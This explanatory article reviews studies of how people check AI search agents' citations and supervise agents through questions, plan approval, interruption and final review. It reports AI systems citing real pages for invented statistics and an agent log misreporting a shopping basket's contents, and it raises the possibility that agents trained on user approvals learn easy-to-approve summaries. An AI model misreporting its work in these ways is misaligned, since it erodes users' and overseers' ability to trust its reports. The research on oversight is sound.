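Anyone who clicks a link will notice if the page is missing. Invented rulings in court filings are the best-known examples of missing sources, but systems that search the web produce broken links too. Some links didn't work when Yazan and colleagues used such a chatbot to prepare answers for their experiment, so they kept generating answers until every link worked. A dead link doesn't prove that the model invented it, since websites remove pages and add paywalls. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search tools and research agents, and its software couldn't read about 15% of the linked pages for reasons like these.

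An unsupported claim is harder to catch when the cited page opens and looks relevant. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, gave advice on bereavement fares and linked to a page that contradicted it. In one research agent that Hirsch and colleagues examined, the component that wrote the final report repeatedly cited a real source for a precise statistic that was invented.

Disagreement that the answer leaves out is the hardest problem to detect, because every link in the answer can be sound. The passenger has to run her own search to find it.

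### Checking one sentence

Suppose the agent writes, "Your flight arrived more than three hours late, so the airline owes you €400", and links to the regulator's page. (The rule and the times are invented.) The passenger clicks the link and sees within ten seconds that the page exists and belongs to the regulator. She searches it for "400" and after a minute finds a table that gives this amount for flights over a certain distance. She reads for another minute and confirms the three-hour limit, but also finds an exception for bad weather. She then spends a minute looking up the distance of her flight and three more searching for the cause of the delay, and finds a notice in which the airline blames the weather.

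After about six minutes, she knows that the page supports the amount and the time limit, but not the conclusion that the airline owes her money. An audit could rate this citation as supported or unsupported, depending on whether it tested the rule or the conclusion. She also had to leave the linked page to find out that the airline would dispute her claim.

Measured times for checking answers vary widely. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked a link and 1.08 minutes when they didn't, but the questions were simple and had only two possible answers. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators, all graduate students, took about ten minutes per task to decide whether one sentence in a report matched the material that a component of the agent had received and whether it had the right citations.

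Few people will check every statement in a whole report. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, reports from GPT-5's deep research mode contained 142 statements on average. Checking them all would take nearly two and a half hours at one minute each, and almost 24 hours at ten minutes each.

### How often citations fail

The same audit, from August 2025, used a language model to split each answer into statements and judge whether the linked pages supported them. Of the 303 questions, 168 were about matters of public debate, and experts in various fields contributed the rest. The table covers the research agents and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

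| System | Citations that supported their statement | Relevant statements that no listed page supported | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
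| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy, but GPT-5's web search scored below that, at 31.4%. A long list of sources did not guarantee quality. YouChat's agent listed an average of 57 pages per answer but cited only about a third of them.

Several of the audit's figures need caution. Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3% in the paper's text, ten points lower than in its table. GPT-5 deep research scores exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which may be a copying error. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, of which three or four were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost none of their relevant statements had any support. The model's judgments of support also matched human judgments only moderately (a correlation of 0.62 over 100 checks). These problems make the audit weak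 evidence about which product was best, though it is still good evidence that citations often failed.

The last column comes closest to measuring whether answers left out disagreement. The audit counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. But the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", so a one-sided answer was roughly what the user had asked for. The audit also didn't record which pages the agents had read but left out.

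Hirsch and colleagues' audit from August 2026 is newer but covers only three open-source agents, each tested on 20 research requests. AI-Q gave a supporting citation for 58.7% of the sentences that needed one (a measure called citation recall), compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model.

A sentence can fail this test and still be true. Most of AI-Q's errors were citation mistakes, not hallucinations. If the errors the researchers traced are typical, about 13% of AI-Q's sentences were hallucinations (31% of the 41.3% that failed). The figure for MS-Agent would be about 8%, although its citation recall was only half as high as AI-Q's. Some MS-Agent reports cited the agent's internal notes instead of web pages, which is useless to a reader but doesn't make the sentence false.

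Errors were much more common when a component combined several pages. Components that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the samples. In AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and the component that turned these summaries into notes made mistakes in 71%.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes on AI-Q, using 50 requests. One gave the final writer excerpts from the pages instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each fix raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%, but the standard errors were around four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Even after the fixes, about three sentences in ten lacked proper support. Neither audit tested the commercial agents on sale in late 2026, which may do better.

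### What people do with links

Kim and colleagues tested links and explanations in the same experiment. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with three links, an explanation, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
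| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. (In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) But search agents usually give an explanation as well, and with both, people accepted almost as many wrong answers as with neither. Links also raised people's confidence when the chatbot was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

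Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still got 63% of these questions wrong after opening at least one page, even though all the linked pages were real and relevant and most of their content was accurate. The experiment therefore shows how much good links help, but provides little evidence about links as unreliable as those in the audits.

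In the coffee study, 38 of the 57 participants clicked nothing. One of the chatbot's three replies contained an error, but its links led to the correct facts. Degachi and colleagues had hoped a friendlier chatbot would encourage people to check. People loaded source pages more often with the friendly version than with a scientific-sounding one, but they were no more accurate. Four participants loaded pages more than 20 times each, which could easily distort the comparison in such a small group.

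Counting clicks on citations misses people who check elsewhere. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a button for ordinary Google search sat beside the chatbot. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of these pages. Checking depended much more on the person than on the question, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit pages other than AI tools.

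When the chatbot was wrong, no kind of checking, including visiting ordinary pages, consulting other AI tools and sending the chatbot more messages, significantly predicted whether people got the right answer. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions with confusing or conflicting search results, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from those results. People who checked were therefore likely to find the same mistake, which may explain the result. Checking probably works better when the error comes from the agent rather than from the search results.

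Records of real conversations don't include clicks or searches elsewhere, so they can't show how often people check answers. Biswas and Lin found that users visibly questioned the chatbot in 28.7% of exchanges. This figure includes requests for evidence, corrections, and cases where people merely asked "Are you sure?", but it leaves out users who read an answer and never replied. The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

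### Evidence for each claim

If people don't check answers because it takes too long, a better display might help. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits both an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. The tool marks claims in the answer that have no support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out, but it can't detect omissions from papers outside its collection.

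Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. They used the new tool for one draft and ordinary source links for the other. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with the tool and 4.22 with the links, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44). But they kept about as much of its text. The study measured reliance like this:

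reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The average was 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it, not a significant difference. Participants also found the tool harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning to use the tool left participants less time for editing, or that its openness made the whole system seem trustworthy even as they grew warier of the AI. The tool may also have raised some people's trust and lowered others', and the effects on editing cancelled out.

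The measure is another possible reason. Someone who checks a sentence, finds it correct and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never looked. Correcting one false number in a 300-word draft would lower the score by less than 0.01, however much the number mattered. People in the experiment didn't edit more, but they may still have caught more errors.

### Better citations and automatic checks

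AVA, a research assistant from the World Bank, makes checking quicker by limiting what it can cite. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include World Bank staff, describes how it answers from a library of more than 4,000 of the bank's reports. Each citation points to a specific page, and a user can hover over it to read the quoted passage or click to open the report with the passage highlighted. With a similar link, the passenger would not have had to search for "400".

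AVA can also decline to answer. A separate model checks what share of the draft's claims have direct support and whether the sources agree. If either score is too low, or the evidence is too thin, AVA gives the user a reason for not answering and suggests other questions. It declined 40% to 70% of queries when the library held about 50 reports, and under 10% after it grew to its full size in July 2025. Refusals should fall as the available evidence grows, but the drop doesn't show that the extra answers were right.

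Of the 118 users who completed a final survey, 82.2% agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy, and 65% of the 100 people who answered a pop-up survey found its citations relevant. More than 2,000 people had access to AVA, so these ratings may come mainly from those who liked it enough to keep using it. The ratings also don't measure how often a cited page supports the claim it is cited for. A library from one institution is also likely to leave out much of the disagreement with that institution.

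Aaron Tay, a librarian who tests AI tools for academic search, makes a broader case for trusting some agents more than plain chatbots in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*. He accepts that a model answering from memory may invent sources. But developers can surround the model with software that runs fixed checks in code and makes the model verify each claim against an independent source. He thinks this makes most of the risk manageable, at least for claims that such sources can confirm.

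One of Tay's examples is a search for datasets in a library's catalogue. The model drew on its memory to search for a suitable database, ExecuComp, by name, apparently to confirm that the library had it. Its memory could have been wrong, but the catalogue showed whether the database was available. Tay has also built a tool for searching medical literature that uses code to enforce important steps and logs every decision. He bases his argument on hands-on testing and gives no error rates.

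The argument is strongest for missing pages. Code can look up a title or web address and get the same result every time if the index is sound, though Tay warns that Google Scholar contains entries for works that may not exist. Deciding whether a page supports a sentence takes judgement, and developers often leave that to another language model. In Hirsch and colleagues' audit, the automatic verdicts matched the human ones for only 76% of 50 sentences. Such a check would still catch many bad citations, but users shouldn't take a pass as proof that the page supports the sentence.

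Checking each claim also can't reveal a page that the agent never looked for, such as the airline's account of the delay. A passenger who knew to look for this gap could find it in a log of the agent's searches.

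## How users supervise an agent at work

The passenger can use citations to check an answer once the work is done, but by then her agent may have filed the claim. People can also step in earlier by answering the agent's questions, approving its plan, stopping a run or taking over the browser. In studies, people often didn't know when to use these controls, and some controls made them less careful with the result.

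### The control people have and the control they use

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* tested two 2025 products, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The 31 participants had never used an agent, but most used chatbots often. Each participant thought aloud while doing two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with up to 20 minutes per task. Both products let users take over the agent's computer and then return control.

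Operator asked people to take over and log in to Google Slides, but some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. "You're throwing the job back at me," one complained. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working, but some participants didn't notice the invitation to give them, and others feared that a message would derail it. One wanted a pause button to use "if it's going off the rails".

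Fourteen participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Many didn't realise anything was wrong, particularly with Operator, which tended to freeze without an error message. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. The paper doesn't report how many of the 14 missed an error, and the interviewer's questions when an agent was completely blocked may have alerted some of them. Despite the errors, average usability scores ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task.

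OpenAI has since replaced Operator, so users may see fewer silent freezes now. The confusion about taking over could last longer, because any agent that needs a password has to hand control back to the user. A frozen agent does little harm in itself, but someone who can't tell a stalled agent from a working one is also unlikely to notice when an agent is booking the wrong flight.

Even people who use agents every day can struggle to supervise them. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agent's traces illegible, and watching often felt like a waste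 of time. One participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it."

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also used the displayed reasoning to keep track of agents, but several skipped it or gave up reading it because it took too long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

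### Four chances to step in

Users can intervene at four points, and each suits a different kind of mistake. The table applies them to the passenger's claim.

| When | What the passenger does | What she can catch | What may get past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Answers "Which Tuesday flight?" | A missing fact the agent asks about | A gap the agent hasn't recognised |
| Once there is a plan | Approves "find the flight, check the rules, fill in the form" | A missing or unwanted step | A sensible step carried out badly |
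| During the run | Stops the agent when it opens the wrong email | A wrong turn, before later steps build on it | Whatever happens while she is away, or that she can't follow |
| Afterwards | Compares the form with her own records | A wrong result, whatever caused it | Choices the result doesn't show, and actions already taken |

None of the experiments below compares all four on the same task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* summarises the closest comparison, which covers ways to oversee computer-using agents. The method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected how well they corrected them. A user who stops an agent at the right moment may therefore still not know what to fix.

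### Questions beforehand

Asking the user a question seems the safest option for an agent, because the user knows the fact it needs. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect how people check the agent's answer.

The study's 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat, with three firm requirements for each. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences and then gave an answer that matched those preferences. The other half got an answer straight away. One of each person's three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks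 to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants who answered questions were also more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Across both groups, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI.

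The rise from 39% to 52% probably overstates how many more errors people missed. Participants who hadn't been asked about their preferences requested more changes for reasons of taste, and an answer didn't count as accepted if they requested any change to it. Acceptance of the faulty paragraph itself rose from 57% to 66%, and people named the error in 30% of wrong answers, down from 38%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

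There is firmer evidence that people checked less carefully on the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants who got questions accepted 60% of wrong answers when the error concerned one of those topics, compared with 43% when it concerned the topic the assistant hadn't raised. They named 23% of the errors on the topics it had asked about and 37% of those on the other topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes the matter feel settled, or that people look less closely at text that reflects their wishes, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, once the passenger has told her agent which flight she means, she may be less likely to notice that it has entered the wrong arrival time for that flight.

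This doesn't mean agents should stop asking questions, because both groups in the experiment saw the same number of errors, whereas a good question should prevent some. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to reduce wrong answers by more than a quarter before users accepted fewer of them (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). Asking which flight to claim for could easily achieve that, but asking how the passenger would like her letter worded probably wouldn't.

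### Approving a plan

An agent's plan is short enough to read, but the agent may not follow it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that lets people edit its plan, take over its browser and approve actions that can't be undone.

Even with these controls, the person and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These aren't typical failure rates, because the researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors and participants ran all three at once. In most of the faulty recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the section on appetizers. Nobody could have predicted that from its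 plan, which was to find all the appetizers with tuna. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

Developers make a similar mistake with plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, as cited by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues also cite work in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. In the earlier comparison of ways to present reasoning, people liked plans best but found fewer errors in them than in plain steps.

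An agent can instead ask for approval in stages. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites research in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early error can spoil every later step and force a restart. For the passenger, the best time to confirm would be just after the agent picks the flight. But users who prefer these checkpoints may still not use them well.

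### Interrupting the agent during the run

To interrupt at the right moment, users need to know which of the agent's steps matter. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat, to help with this. It uses a separate model to read the agent's work as it happens, and shows cards naming decisions that the user's request left open. If someone asks for an app to organise a shared meal, for example, a card might show the formula the agent chose to calculate the number of dishes. The panel also suggests ideas and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

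Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with the panel and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web apps.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Felt their attention was fragmented (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
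| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

While the agent was still running, six participants discovered that it had made decisions they didn't want. One saw what kind of game it was building, realised they wanted something else and intervened. In the task without the panel, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished app appeared.

Participants welcomed the extra mental demand when it meant thinking harder about their task, but they also spent effort working out how the panel's suggestions related to the agent's work. A designer who couldn't code saw no use in cards about an algorithm and wanted ones about spacing and fonts. Others felt overwhelmed when suggestions came too quickly or concerned steps too far ahead.

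Pu and colleagues didn't plant errors or measure whether the finished work was better, so the experiment shows more engagement but not better supervision. It also can't isolate the effect of the decision cards, because the panel included a chat and other suggestions. The browser log missed some distractions, such as when a participant picked up a phone with the agent still on screen. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat, so they could miss an important decision if the panel leaves it out.

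*InterDeepResearch* gives users more direct control. They can stop a research agent at any point, quote something it has found and send it in a new direction. Fifteen frequent users of such agents rated this ability 4.4 out of 5 on average. Two of them also said that seeing the agent's steps made them more confident.

The researchers did not check whether the answers users felt confident about were right. They also planted no errors in the user study and gave nobody a different interface for comparison. They measured the system's accuracy on two standard sets of questions, where it performed well, but nobody intervened during those runs. The results therefore can't show that steering improves answers, or that users can tell a good answer from a bad one.

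Relying on users to notice trouble may be asking too much of them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative websites, argues that agents should themselves alert users to uncertainty or a risk of manipulation, and let them take back control at any time.

### Reviewing the finished work

Users who review an agent's answer carefully can still miss that it is wrong for their situation when it matches their request. The teacher buying aquarium tickets checked the price, but nothing in the answer gave the teacher reason to question the agent's assumption that every child lived in the state. A more accurate agent could make the same mistake, because it could not know where the children live.

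In *Agentic Path Maps*, the source of this example, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that an agent can't reasonably interrupt its user about every such assumption. They propose letting the agent finish, then showing the user how the result would differ under other assumptions. Before buying anything, the teacher would see one price for a class of state residents and another for a class that includes visitors.

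Their 48-person experiment, described earlier, tested a simpler version of this idea. Each participant saw a single extreme analysis of one research question and either three or nine analyses of another. The researchers measured the weight of advice, the time people spent reviewing, and the effort they reported on scales from 1 to 9. The table gives the estimated differences, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

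| | Several analyses compared with one | Nine analyses compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Review time, in seconds | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (−64 to 115) |
| Effort due to the difficulty of the material | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Effort due to the display | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
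| Effort that helps learning | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

Seeing several analyses made people rely less on an extreme result, but it took them more than two extra minutes and a little more effort. Nine analyses were not clearly better than three. With nine, estimated reliance on extremes was slightly lower and estimated work slightly higher, but every range in the last column includes zero. Only 24 people saw each version, so nine may still have a small benefit. The three analyses included the lowest, middle and highest results, so they already showed people how widely the answers varied.

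The experiment suggests why reviewers need help. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative to the choices the agent had made. The experiment doesn't show whether the teacher would have avoided the surcharge, because participants had no private facts, like the children's home addresses, that made one analysis right for them.

Helping people find errors faster may not help them find more errors. After their first study of Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with it than with the original display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process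 had seemed reasonable.

In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants completed 71 tasks in which a coding agent's code had an error that the supplied checks didn't reveal. They went beyond the required check in 65 of these tasks, for instance by running an example or asking the agent a question. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the error in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. They fixed 28 of the 71 errors. When they missed an error, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

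People who fixed the error spent about 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. They probably spent the pauses reading and thinking. A company that judged supervision by counting clicks and messages would have drawn the wrong conclusion about these users.

### Forced pauses

If careful reviewers take longer, a product could make everyone slow down. Pu and colleagues cite research in which deliberate slowdowns encouraged reflection and reduced over-reliance. Zheng and colleagues cite similar results for designs that push people to think, though users rated those designs lower. A company that judges its agent mainly by user satisfaction might therefore remove a pause that was preventing mistakes.

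People don't always use a pause well. In the experiment on clarifying questions, people had to spend at least 20 seconds on each answer. Most took longer but still accepted about half of the wrong answers unchanged. The experiment had no group without the delay, so the delay may still have prevented some errors. In HAT-Lab, an alert that people had to acknowledge helped more of them notice a deception than a small reminder did, but most still missed it.

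Pauses probably work better when they come with a specific task. Asking the passenger to type her flight number before she sees the agent's choice would make her recall the fact that matters. Making her wait after the agent has filled in the form would give her time to check it, but she would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

The studies described so far looked at single sessions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that continued use makes the problem worse and that the design of agents is largely to blame. Users have to pursue their own goal while supervising software that works faster than they can read. They approve one request after another until they stop reading closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Since the agent does the work, users also get less practice in the skills needed to judge it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge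 described this as an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

The paper adds that developers could unintentionally make this worse. If they treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, approvals from tired users will count as much as those from alert ones. Training could then favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve without careful checking.

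This position paper has no experiment of its own, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Several studies have found that people approve things without examining them. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other settings, including essay writing, older kinds of automation and developers' own accounts. The paper presents the training problem as a possibility, not something researchers have observed.

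One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise partway through a longer plan. Dissanayake and colleagues' results partly support both sides. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but were better at recognising the errors. Practice may explain part of the gain, and people who use search agents rarely get such clear feedback.

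Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a failure they could see, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence of how long the effect lasts.

Another objection is that constant checking removes the reason to delegate. If the passenger's agent makes 20 choices while preparing her claim and she spends half a minute checking each, she will spend ten minutes supervising, which may be longer than filling in the form herself. Dissanayake and colleagues also write that exhaustive review "would forfeit the point of delegation".

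Mitchell and colleagues would limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions so that people can review them together, and save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, rather than require exhaustive review. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly matches oversight to the possible harm, and recommends that agents prefer drafts and other reversible steps. An agent could then prepare the passenger's claim without approval but ask before sending it.

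Choosing which decisions to show her is harder. Sending the claim is an obvious one, because it has consequences outside the agent. Picking the flight looks like a routine lookup, and if the agent has overlooked the second flight in her inbox, it can't report that there was a choice. A separate model like Sidecar's might catch the omission, but only if the second flight appears in the material it can read.
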